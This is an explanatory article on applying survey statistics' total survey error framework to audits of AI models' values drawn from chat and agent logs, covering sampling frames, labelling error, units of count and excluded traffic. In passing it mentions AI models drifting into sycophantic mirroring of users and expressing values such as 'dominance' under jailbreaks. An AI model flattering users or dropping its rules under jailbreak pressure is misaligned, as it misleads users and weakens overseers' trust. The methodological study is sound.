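# Total survey error in audits of AI models' values from usage logs

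## What are total survey error and a deployment sample?

Total survey error is the difference between an estimate from a sample and the true figure for the population it is meant to describe. Survey statisticians developed the idea during the twentieth century. It includes the error that comes from which people happened to be in the sample, which is the only kind that a poll's published margin of error reflects. It also includes errors from other sources, such as an outdated list of telephone numbers, respondents who misread a question, or a clerk who types in the wrong answer.

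The same reasoning applies to a newer kind of study, in which developers and outside researchers sample the logs of AI chatbots to learn how models behave in practice. These logs contain what users type and what the model replies. A deployment sample is a set of real conversations or agent sessions (runs in which a model carries out a task with software tools) from the logs of a model in public use. Some of these studies audit values by counting the values expressed in a model's responses. An expressed value is a consideration about what is good or right, such as honesty or harm reduction, that a response states or shows. It is a property of the text, not a disposition inside the model.

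In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Opus 4.7 leans toward caution on subjective tasks. Its report, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, draws on 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat site, split equally across three models and twenty languages. An AI model, the labelling model, read each conversation and marked each of 339 values as present or absent. The researchers then reduced these labels to four axes based on which values tended to occur together, and one of the axes runs from deference to caution. On that axis the average Opus 4.7 conversation sat 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, while the averages for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sat 0.14 and 0.09 toward deference. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026 and the labelling model was Sonnet 4.6, one of the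 three models studied.

That is a huge sample by polling standards. The result could still be wrong, or mean less than it seems to, for several reasons, and hardly any of them depend on the sample's size.

### The parts of the error

Specification error is the gap between the concept of interest and the quantity a study sets out to measure. Zero on Anthropic's axis is the average over all the conversations in the sample, so the finding is that Opus 4.7 is more cautious than two sibling models. For a reader who wants to know whether Opus 4.7 is cautious by some outside standard, the 0.24 does not measure the right quantity.

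The target population is all the interactions a conclusion should apply to. The sampling frame is the logs researchers can draw from. Coverage error occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes material outside it. A frame of Claude.ai conversations leaves out companies that use Claude through its programming interface (API), and the restriction to subjective tasks leaves out much of what happens on Claude.ai.

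In a survey, nonresponse error comes from sampled people who refuse to take part or skip a question. In usage logs, users who withhold their data can cause a similar error. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that, for one 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. If those users differ from the ones who declined, the estimate shifts.

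Sampling error is the chance error from looking at only part of the frame. Measurement error is the gap between the label a conversation gets and the correct label. For example, Sonnet 4.6 might tag "harm reduction" in a reply that only mentions a risk. Processing error enters after collection, when researchers filter, group, suppress or edit the data. For instance, the four axes keep about 15 percent of the variation in the labels, so the headline result leaves out any differences between the models in the rest.

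The last component is adjustment error, which arises when analysts reweight or statistically correct a sample to make it resemble the population. Anthropic took roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language, so a plain average counts Dutch as heavily as English. To describe the typical Claude.ai conversation, an analyst would have to weight each language by its share of real traffic, and a mistake in the weights would carry over into the estimate. Anthropic also controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values. A model also supplied the labels for those three things, and errors in the labels would make the correction less accurate.

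### Bias, variance and sample size

Statisticians sum up total error as mean squared error (MSE). Imagine repeating the whole study many times. The MSE is the average squared distance between the estimate $\hat\theta$ and the true figure $\theta$, and it splits in two:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2] = (E[\hat\theta]-\theta)^2 + E[(\hat\theta-E[\hat\theta])^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

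The split follows from writing the error as the sum of two differences, the estimate minus its long-run average $E[\hat\theta]$ and that average minus the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because an estimate's deviations from its own average cancel out over many repetitions. The first square averages to the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes between repetitions. The second is the squared bias, which is the same in every repetition.

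Suppose a model expresses some value in 20 percent of its conversations. The logs over-represent users who elicit it, and the labelling model tags it slightly too often, so the average estimate over repeated audits would be 23 percent. The bias is 3 percentage points. For a simple random sample of $n$ conversations, the variance of the estimate is $0.23 \times 0.77 / n$, and the standard error is its square root.

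| Conversations | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Root of the MSE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.33 | 3 | 3.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 3 | 3.03 |
| 300,000 | 0.08 | 3 | 3.00 |

Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 300,000 conversations cuts the standard error by a factor of 17 but the total error by less than a tenth. An unbiased random sample of about 180 conversations would be as accurate as the biased sample of 300,000. The larger sample also makes the usual 95 percent confidence interval more misleading. The interval contains the true value of 20 percent in roughly four audits out of ten with 1,000 conversations, but almost never with 300,000, because it narrows around a biased estimate.

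Bias has several sources, and Lyberg (2019), in *Total Error*, a lecture on the history of the field, writes them out separately:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = (B_{\text{spec}}+B_{\text{frame}}+B_{\text{nonresp}}+B_{\text{meas}}+B_{\text{proc}}+B_{\text{model}})^2 + V_{\text{samp}}+V_{\text{meas}}+V_{\text{proc}}+V_{\text{model}}+\text{covariances}$$

Here "frame" means coverage, and "model" means the statistical modelling that includes adjustment. The biases are summed before squaring, so they can cancel. If a labelling model overcounts a value by 4 points and the logs leave out users whose conversations would have added 4 points, the estimate is right by accident. Switching to a better labelling model would then make the estimate worse.

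### From surveys to digital traces

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of random sampling that lets pollsters calculate a margin of error. Lyberg recounts that the theory worked only if all other errors were very small, and that people doubted early on that they were. In 1944 W. Edwards Deming listed thirteen factors that affect a survey's usefulness, including nonresponse, interviewers and processing, but not coverage. The phrase "total survey error" came later. Statisticians at the US Census Bureau built mathematical models of the combined error in the 1950s and 1960s. They advised reducing biases as far as possible so that the variance, which anyone can calculate from the sample, would approximate the whole mean squared error (MSE) well.

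By 2010, when Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg reviewed the field in *Total survey error*, the framework had become the organising structure of survey methodology. They acknowledged that estimating each component takes extra studies, such as interviewing the same people twice, which most surveys never do. They therefore saw the framework's lasting value in the design stage, where it helps to balance costs against errors. Groves and Little (2011), in *Missing Conceptual Components, and Design-Based/Model-Based Viewpoints*, also complained that many of the components are burdensome and slow to measure.

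Logs add a difficulty that early survey statisticians did not have, because nobody designed the logs to answer a research question. *Total Error Frameworks for Found Data* (Biemer and Amaya) uses the term "found data" for records that exist for another purpose but might still support inferences about a population. *Total error in a big data world* (Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon, 2020) adapts the survey framework to such data, which may be cheaper and more timely than a survey but has its own errors.

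*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed version for online behaviour. It covers digital traces, such as posts, searches and likes, and its running example is measuring approval of a US president from tweets. It keeps the survey researchers' division between errors of measurement (a tweet may not be about how the president does his job) and errors of representation (people who tweet may differ from people who vote). It also adds errors that surveys do not have in the same form. The design of a platform shapes what people write on it, as Twitter's 280-character limit did. A keyword search for "Trump" also returns tweets about Melania Trump and about playing a trump card. Sampling tweets instead of people gives heavy users a higher chance of inclusion because they post more.

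That last problem carries straight over to chatbots, where one person may hold a single conversation in a month and another may hold hundreds.

### How a deployment sample comes about

Anthropic studies its logs with a tool called Anthropic Insights. The tool was called Clio until August 2026, when the company added a note about the new name to the post that had introduced it, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Claude reads and labels the conversations so that researchers see only aggregates. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues' *Clio* (2024) describes how the tool works and shows the usual stages of a log audit.

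The process begins with logging, and some traffic never becomes available. For example, the researchers left out organisations with "zero retention" agreements. Researchers then deliberately exclude other traffic. The 2024 results covered the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai but no business customers. Researchers can also narrow the sample by topic by having a model answer a yes-or-no screening question about each conversation.

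The next step is the random draw, which Tamkin and colleagues made in two ways. In one, they sampled conversations directly, so that long and short ones had the same chance of selection. In the other, they sampled individual replies and kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation, which favours long conversations. The choice can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose half of all conversations contain one reply and half contain nine, and a value appears in 10 percent of the short ones and 30 percent of the long ones. Sampling conversations gives an estimate of 20 percent. Sampling replies selects a long conversation nine times out of ten and gives 28 percent. A large sample costs little by comparison, since Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at 48.81 dollars.

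In the next stage, labelling, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Researchers write these questions, which Anthropic calls facets. A facet can be open-ended ("what task is the user working on?") or multiple-choice. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice facets. Answers to open-ended facets go through a further stage, grouping. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, a standard algorithm called k-means gathers similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a title and a summary for each cluster. The July 2026 values study used present-or-absent labels for 339 values, condensed from the 3,307 that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) found in the replies of earlier Claude models.

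The final stage is releasing the aggregates. The tool drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. When Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies in 2026, its staff also reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing the results. The outside researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

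WildChat is the main public alternative. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, set up a public website where anyone could use two chatbots running on OpenAI's models for free and without an account. Users had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that the largest public release covers chats from April 2023 to July 2025, with models from GPT-3.5 to o1. The release omits conversations that a filter flagged as toxic.

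Anyone can download WildChat and check a label against the text. But its publisher, the Allen Institute for AI, warns that the collection site mostly attracted developers and others connected with the IT sector, and that anonymity may have affected what people asked. An auditor therefore has to choose between a company's own logs, which record the traffic of interest but which outsiders cannot read, and an open dataset that records different traffic.

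Even when a dataset is open, researchers may exclude much of it before drawing a sample. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations that go wrong, started from an earlier WildChat release with 1,039,785 transcripts. It kept the 478,498 in English (46 percent), removed those that ended in an immediate refusal or had an adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable tag, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Removing those conversations was reasonable for the study's purpose but would be a serious loss in an audit of values, because a model has the most reason to state its objections when a user asks for something objectionable.

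### Survey stages and their counterparts in a log audit

The table below pairs each stage of a log audit with its counterpart in a survey. The last column gives Lyberg's ratings for each source of error in a typical survey.

| Survey stage | Source of error | Counterpart in a log audit | Risk in a typical survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | Specification | Decide what counts as an expressed value, and whether to count turns, conversations or users | High bias, low variance |
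| Obtain a list of the population | Coverage | Choose the logs: products, plans, languages, dates | High bias, low variance |
| Draw the sample | Sampling | Draw conversations or single replies at random | Low bias, high variance |
| Win respondents' cooperation | Nonresponse | Lose the users who withhold consent | High bias, medium variance |
| Put the questions and record the answers | Measurement | Users write the prompts, the model replies, a labelling model tags the replies | High bias, high variance |
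| Code and edit the answers | Processing | Filter, cluster, drop small groups, redact | High bias, high variance |
| Weight and model the results | Adjustment | Weight to real traffic, control for task and topic | High bias, high variance |

The rating for sampling variance clearly falls when the data come from logs, because a company can label 300,000 conversations, while a pollster may be able to afford only a thousand interviews. A larger sample does not reduce bias, so the high ratings for bias remain.

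No published audit of a model's values appears to have worked through the full list of error sources, but some studies use parts of the framework. Anthropic's July 2026 study adjusts for differences in what users ask. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) models its "total evaluation error" on the survey framework; it deals with the reliability of AI judges but does not address coverage. An audit that applied the full framework could take its error sources and formula from survey research, and could follow Sen and colleagues in treating traces separately from the people who left them.

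In a poll, a pollster puts one question to many people, whereas in a log audit many people write their own questions and a single respondent, the model, answers all of them. Sen and colleagues study traces to learn about the users who produced them, but auditors of values use the same kind of record to try to describe the model. Users are then part of the measuring instrument, because who they are and what they ask affect every figure, even when an auditor cares only about the model's behaviour.

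The word "error" also becomes harder to use. Smith (2011) argued in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective* that survey researchers should either reserve it for differences between a true value and a measured one, or rename the framework "total survey measurement variation". Many survey questions have a true answer, such as a person's age or whether they voted. Whether a reply about a risky investment expresses "harm reduction" is less settled, and two careful readers may disagree. Until someone writes down what counts as the correct label, an auditor can tell that two labels differ but not which one is wrong.

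## What quantity does an audit of a model's values estimate?

*Values in the Wild*, published by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic in April 2025, was the first large audit of this kind. It examined which values Claude expresses in everyday use. The paper gives a definition, but its headline figures can stand for several different quantities.

### The Values in the Wild study

Huang and colleagues drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations held on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded in 91 percent of them, and other Claude 3 and 3.5 models responded in the rest. The results therefore describe models now several generations old.

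A smaller Claude model first removed the conversations that called mainly for facts, which left 308,210 subjective ones, or 44 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each one and listed the values in the assistant's replies, using one to four words per value. It also listed the values the user stated and chose one of seven labels for how the assistant responded to them, from strong support to strong resistance.

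The lists contained 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the subjective conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time. The researchers sorted the values into five families. Practical values such as efficiency made up 31.4 percent of all mentions, epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge) 22.2 percent, social values 21.4 percent, protective values 13.9 percent and personal values 11.1 percent.

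Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent of conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5 percent. It reframed them in 6.6 percent, acknowledging the user's concern but offering another way to look at it. It strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent, typically when the user wanted help with something harmful or unethical.

### What counts as expressing a value

Huang and colleagues count any "normative consideration that appears to influence an AI response" as a value. They judge this from the replies and make no claim about the model's inner properties. This restriction makes the study possible, because a labelling model has access to Claude's replies but not to the reasons behind them.

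Their methods section, however, defines a value more strongly, as a consideration that "guides how a model reasons about or settles upon a response". Guiding a response means helping to cause it, and a transcript does not record causes, so the data support only the weaker wording. For example, a reply about an investment might mention risk because training made the model cautious in general, or because the user had just asked about risk.

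Even the weaker definition leaves a choice between values that a reply states and values that it only demonstrates. The paper's appendix gives an example from WildChat in which the assistant shortens product titles for a user's online shop. The labelling model listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence when instructed to identify the values that the assistant demonstrated, but listed none when instructed to identify only values that the assistant explicitly stated.

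Across the full sample, helpfulness falls from 23.4 percent of conversations to 2.5 percent if only explicit statements count, and thoroughness becomes the most common value, at 4.0 percent. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because they measure different quantities. A reader who takes the 23.4 percent as the share of conversations in which Claude explicitly speaks in favour of helpfulness has made a specification error. *The Missing Link*, a paper on how researchers get from theory to data, traces such errors to flaws in conceptualisation, the step in which researchers decide which observable attributes stand for a concept.

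The label "strong resistance" has a similar problem. The labelling model had instructions to use it when the assistant challenged the user's values, but also when the assistant refused a request or declined to answer at any point. The 3.0 percent is therefore partly a refusal rate. A refusal may express a value, but measuring how often Claude challenges its users' values requires a narrower count.

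Text that Claude writes on a user's behalf is harder still to classify. If someone asks for a prayer, religious devotion shapes the reply and so fits the definition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether to attribute the devotion to Claude. Claude's willingness to write the prayer suggests some acceptance, but Claude can accommodate a request without endorsing the view it expresses.

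### Prevalence, response in context and disposition

A reader who sees the 3.0 percent figure might conclude that Claude rarely resists its users. That conclusion could be about prevalence (how often resistance occurs in actual use), response in context (how Claude would react to a particular kind of request), or disposition (a stable tendency that Claude carries from one situation to the next). The study directly estimates only prevalence.

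Prevalence mixes the model's behaviour with its users' habits, as a simple formula shows:

$$P = \sum_c u_c\, r_c$$

Here $c$ is a context, such as a type of task. The usage share $u_c$ is the fraction of conversations in that context, and $r_c$ is the rate at which the behaviour occurs there. The shares add up to one, so $P$ is an average of the rates, weighted by how often people use the model in each context.

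The rates differ a great deal between tasks. In the main sample, Huang and colleagues found strong resistance in 9.4 percent of creative writing conversations and 0.7 percent of software development conversations. A hypothetical service has only these two uses, and creative writing makes up 20 percent of its conversations at the start.

| Situation | Creative writing: share of use | Creative writing: resistance | Software: share of use | Software: resistance | Overall prevalence |
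|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 9.4% | 80% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| More people write fiction | 40% | 9.4% | 60% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| More people write fiction, and a new model resists less | 40% | 5.05% | 60% | 0.7% | 2.4% |

In the second row, prevalence rises by about 70 percent although the model has not changed. In the third row, a new model resists fiction writers about half as often as the old one did, but overall prevalence returns to its original value. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of surveys whose answers come from AI models, likewise notes that an error in the shares can cancel an error in the rates in any population average.

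A higher resistance rate does not necessarily mean that a model is more willing to stand up to its users, as the paper's comparison of models shows. In a separate sample of 9,218 subjective conversations, Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users 9.5 percent of the time, about three times the rate in the main sample. But Opus resisted less often than the models in the main sample in both of the tasks that the researchers matched. Its rate was 7.9 percent in creative writing, compared with 9.4 percent in the main sample, and zero in software, compared with 0.7 percent. Creative writing made up 15.3 percent of Opus's tasks, so it contributed only about 1.2 of the 9.5 percentage points. Most of the resistance must have come from other tasks, and we can't tell from the published figures whether Opus was stricter there or its users asked for more objectionable things.

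Prevalence is still a reasonable target. A company that wants to know what its users encountered last week should weight contexts by last week's usage, but the auditor has to state that target in advance. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring what appears in AI-generated answers, distinguishes two cases. If researchers have already defined an outside population, a different sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not the target. If the sample and its weights define the population, new weights create a new target. An auditor who describes the target only as "Claude's values" has not made clear which case applies.

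An auditor can estimate response in context by measuring the rate within a single type of task or by controlling for task type statistically. Anthropic's July 2026 study used statistical controls, so it estimated a different quantity than the 2025 percentages did. But task types are broad. "Creative writing" covers both bedtime stories and violent erotica, and two models may receive different mixtures of them. An experimenter avoids this problem by sending both models the same request.

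A disposition is the most ambitious target because it has to hold across contexts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a few of Claude's values might be dispositions. They cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "transcending specific actions and situations", and report that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least between tasks. But even transparency, the steadiest of the three, varied widely, with a standard deviation across tasks of 1.23 times the mean.

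Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in the experiments reported in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as averting a death or receiving a sum of money. Each model faced the same choices with no stated task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in much the same order in each context, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Finer judgements were much less stable, including the exchange rates that express how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of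 the seven regions, but it did so for none of them when it had no stated task.

These results are compatible with coarse dispositions, such as a preference for saving lives over gaining money, but they are evidence against treating any single figure as a fixed property of the model. Asking without a stated task does not solve the problem, since Trhlik and colleagues found that this condition was often an outlier rather than an average of the others. Varying with context can reasonably be called a disposition too, as when a tactful person speaks differently at a funeral and at a party, but that disposition consists of the whole list of rates $r_c$, including rates for rare contexts, and no weighted average can recover the list. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cautions against concluding too soon that models have no dispositions,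 since the fault may lie in instruments designed for people.

### Who is the respondent?

In a log audit, the model is the respondent and its users are interviewers without a script. Sen and colleagues note that researchers who work with digital traces must accept whatever prompted those traces. Nobody controls which questions a model is asked, so two models may be asked quite different ones.

Users also ask leading questions. Huang and colleagues looked for values that appeared on both sides of a conversation in a second sample with 641,900 subjective conversations from 27 February to 6 March 2025. When the user expressed a value and Claude was supportive, Claude echoed one of the user's values in 20.1 percent of exchanges. The figure was 15.3 percent when Claude reframed the user's values and 1.2 percent when it strongly resisted them.

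Their figures for single values show how strong the link can be. In the main sample, users expressed authenticity in 3.8 percent of conversations, Claude in 6.0 percent, and both in 1.65 percent. So Claude expressed authenticity in about 43 percent of the conversations where the user did, and in about 4.5 percent of the others. If users stopped expressing authenticity, Claude's score for it would probably fall.

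Some of the echo has less to do with influence. Certain tasks, such as writing marketing copy, may bring out authenticity on both sides. The labelling instructions also account for part of it, because the labelling model's first instruction is to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. In the product-title example, the user wanted clarity and efficiency, and the assistant was credited with both just for doing the task. However, the count only includes identical labels, so it misses a reply tagged "brevity" to a user who asked for "conciseness".

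A simulation in *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) separates the two influences more cleanly. One AI model played a user who pushed an assistant toward one of two opposing values, such as self-direction or security. The study tracked three assistant models over ten turns by reading their internal activations. The assistants tended to move in the user's direction, but their starting bias still mattered. Without pressure, they favoured self-direction over security, and a user who pushed for security weakened this preference without reversing it. User pressure did reverse their preference for universalism over power, which was weaker to begin with. These were small open models in ten invented scenarios, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Claude. The pattern suggests that an expressed value depends on both the model's bias and the user's pressure, and a log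 records only the combined result.

Subtracting every echo as contamination would be a mistake, because some echoes are appropriate. Someone who asks for a concise email, for example, should get one. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines one kind of sycophancy as excessive mirroring of a user's perspective, and acknowledges that deciding what is excessive is a normative judgement. Huang and colleagues likewise say they cannot tell which of the echoes were appropriate and which were sycophantic.

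It is also somewhat unclear what "the model" refers to. A reply on Claude.ai depends on the trained network, Anthropic's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The work on psychological profiles treats each model in its default state as one respondent, but describes what counts as an individual model as an open question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean. If a person keeps choosing to help others even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, we learn something about their priorities. Claude's job is to help, so we may learn less from its helpfulness score.

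### Revealed values and silent ones

Huang and colleagues draw on three older ideas to justify inferring a model's values from its behaviour instead of asking it. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could learn what consumers prefer from what they buy. The psychologist Milton Rokeach described values as standards that guide ongoing activities, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson identified values from how people evaluate things in practice. On this view, an assistant that suggests learning new skills to an unhappy employee shows that it values professional growth, even if it never says so.

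Auditors have good reason to prefer behaviour to self-description. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in AI models, cites work by Shen and colleagues that found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between the values researchers elicited from a model and its ratings of actions. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares tests of AI models with the surveys in which economists ask what people would pay for something. It lists two shared worries: whether stated values match behaviour, and whether respondents behave differently when they believe the stakes are real. Logs help with the second worry because their users are real. They help less with the first, since most of what Claude does in a chat is still talk, such as recommending honesty to a user without having to give anything up to be honest itself.

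The analogy with shopping is also incomplete, because a transcript contains only one of the replies Claude could have given. An economist can infer a preference from a purchase because the prices and the budget show what else the shopper could have bought. The labelling model has to infer the alternative replies, and if every plausible reply to a request would be "professional", that label reveals little about Claude. A researcher could collect alternatives by sending the same prompt many times, or to several models, and seeing how the replies vary.

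A more serious objection is that logs cannot show how a model behaves in contexts no user brings up. Such a context has a usage share of zero, and the sample contains no information about the rate there. Rare contexts are nearly as difficult. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a model to classify 10,000 opening requests in English from WildChat, and the model labeled only 92 of them (0.9 percent) as seeking advice. The count is deliberately conservative, because conflicts between values can also arise in other tasks or later in a conversation. WildChat's users are also not typical. Still, at that rate, a dilemma that makes up one in a thousand requests for advice would appear about once in 109,000 requests.

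Anthropic's summary of the study suggests that the 3.0 percent of conversations with strong resistance might show Claude's "deepest, most immovable values", much as a crisis can reveal a person's character. The labels offer some support for this, since Claude stated a value explicitly in 91.4 percent of those conversations, compared with 36.9 percent of those in which the user expressed no values. But an explicit statement only makes a value visible. Testing whether the value is immovable would require applying sustained, controlled pressure and recording when the model stops resisting.

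The same summary attributes rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly to jailbreaks, in which users trick the model into ignoring its rules. This is probably right, but it means the researchers treat some expressed values as Claude's own and others as the work of its users. That distinction requires more than the value labels. It also requires a theory of what the model is like under normal conditions. For a company looking for failures, the jailbroken conversations may be the most useful part of the sample, regardless of who is to blame for them.

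### Turn, conversation or user

An auditor must also choose a unit to count, such as a turn (one reply by the model), a conversation or a user. This choice can change the figure severalfold even if the model's behavior stays the same.

Suppose that each reply independently has a 5 percent chance of expressing a particular value. Ninety light users each hold one conversation with two replies. Ten heavy users each hold thirty conversations with ten replies each. A conversation counts if the value appears in it at least once, and a user counts if the value appears in at least one of their conversations.

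| Unit | Quantity | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Share of replies that express the value | 5% |
| Conversation | Share of conversations in which it appears at least once | 33% |
| User | Share of users who encounter it at least once | 19% |

The conversation figure is so high because a ten-reply conversation has a 40 percent chance of including the value, compared with just under 10 percent for a two-reply conversation. If people held longer conversations, this figure would rise even if the model's replies stayed the same. The user figure is lower because most people use the model lightly. It would rise with a longer study period because each user would have more chances to encounter the value.

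Real replies are not independent, and a model's tendencies may shift during a conversation. In the simulation by Liscio and colleagues, one model, Qwen3-14B, moved toward security and away from self-direction between the first and tenth turns, even when nobody was pushing it to. An audit misses such a shift if it labels only whole conversations or covers only first replies.

*Values in the Wild* uses the conversation as its main unit, but some of its figures have other denominators. Helpfulness appears in 23.4 percent of subjective conversations but makes up about 6 percent of all value mentions, because the average conversation has four mentions. The 3.0 percent rate for strong resistance also refers to all subjective conversations, including the 35.7 percent in which the labelling model found no user values. Excluding those conversations, the rate is 4.7 percent.

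The best unit depends on the claim. The turn is the natural choice for a developer who wants to know how a training change affected the model's replies. A regulator worried about people who repeatedly receive flattering advice needs figures per user, which require the auditor to link conversations to accounts. An auditor cannot tell from the 308,210 conversations how many people met resistance from Claude, because one persistent user could produce the same count as a hundred occasional ones.

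## Which products, plans and users are missing from the logs?

The conversations behind a statement such as "Claude rarely resists its users" come mostly from people on consumer plans who type into a chat window, but the statement seems to cover everyone who uses Claude, on any plan and through any product. Whether this produces coverage error depends on the target population. The 2025 figures from Huang and colleagues have no such error if the target is subjective conversations on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans in one week of February 2025, but they do if someone applies them to Claude in general.

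### What the main studies left out

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, has the longest list of exclusions. The researchers tested a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. An earlier OpenAI study of what people use ChatGPT for classified 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

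Anthropic has drawn several samples since *Values in the Wild*. Besides the sample for its July 2026 values study, it drew roughly 250,000 conversations in the spring of 2026 for each of three outside groups, at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Study | Traffic covered | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | Business plans, API |
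| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude.ai, subjective tasks | API, languages outside the 20 most common |
| Anthropic pilot, Stanford and Oxford | Claude.ai, Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise, API |
| Anthropic pilot, METR | Claude Code, consumers who had opted in to data use | Team, Enterprise, API, other consumers |
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT, "Thinking" models, users who allow data use | Temporary Chats, staff, Enterprise, API, Codex, conversations with attachments, users who do not allow data use |
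| OpenAI's usage study | ChatGPT consumer plans, logged-in adults | Business plans, logged-out users, minors |

Team and Enterprise are plans for organisations, and Max is Anthropic's most expensive consumer plan. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A Temporary Chat is a ChatGPT conversation that the user has chosen to keep out of their history.

Some of these exclusions are harmless or even helpful. OpenAI's employees test its models and may deliberately provoke them, so removing staff traffic brings the sample closer to public use. Excluding attachments is harder to defend on principle, and Williams and colleagues attribute it to a technical limit of their software. People attach contracts, medical results and essays for marking, and a model's comments on such documents can often show caution or candour.

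Williams and colleagues write that their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic", which is the right scope. But in the abstract they refer simply to "production" rates, so someone who reads only the abstract could take the results to describe everything OpenAI's models do.

The largest gap is the same in every row. None of these samples includes business customers.

### Business customers and coding agents

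A company that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A bank might instruct the model to discuss only the customer's accounts and never recommend investments. A games studio might have it play a ruthless pirate. In both products, the model's replies would express different values from its replies on Claude.ai, where Anthropic writes the system prompt, even though the trained network is the same. The experiments by Trhlik and colleagues fit this, because even a change of writing task shifted the models' preferences.

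Businesses also use AI models for different tasks. The September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of usage statistics, contained the first figures on the company's API traffic. Anthropic found more coding and office work in API traffic than on Claude.ai, and less education and writing. It classed 77 percent of business uses as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task with little further input, compared with about 50 percent of uses on Claude.ai. In the January 2026 edition, the ten most common tasks made up 32 percent of API traffic from enterprise customers and 24 percent of use on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026).

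These figures give information about usage shares, which is part of what an auditor needs to estimate prevalence. On Claude.ai, strong resistance was far rarer in software conversations than in creative writing. If the same rates held in API traffic, which has a larger share of coding, resistance would probably be rarer there. But the rates may well differ, because a business's system prompt can change how the model responds to the same request.

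Users also say much less to coding agents than they do in chat. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

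A user who gives an agent only one prompt expresses few values for Claude to support, reframe or resist. Claude's values then have to be inferred from its actions, such as asking before it deletes a file or admitting that a test failed. A labelling model with instructions written for chat may miss these choices. Adding agent sessions to a values audit would therefore require rewriting the labels as well as widening the sampling frame.

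Sampling coding sessions is feasible. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. It included only interactive sessions, which presumably leaves out runs that software starts with no person present to notice a questionable choice.

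### Free and paid plans

Even among consumers, the plan affects which model answers. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) tested how this affects ChatGPT's health advice. He wrote two opening questions for each of 11 health topics, one neutral and one that mentioned a social media influencer. He sent each of the 22 questions 20 times to three models, which gave 1,320 replies. GPT-4o stood for the older free plan, GPT-5.2-chat for the current free plan and GPT-5.2-thinking for the paid plan.

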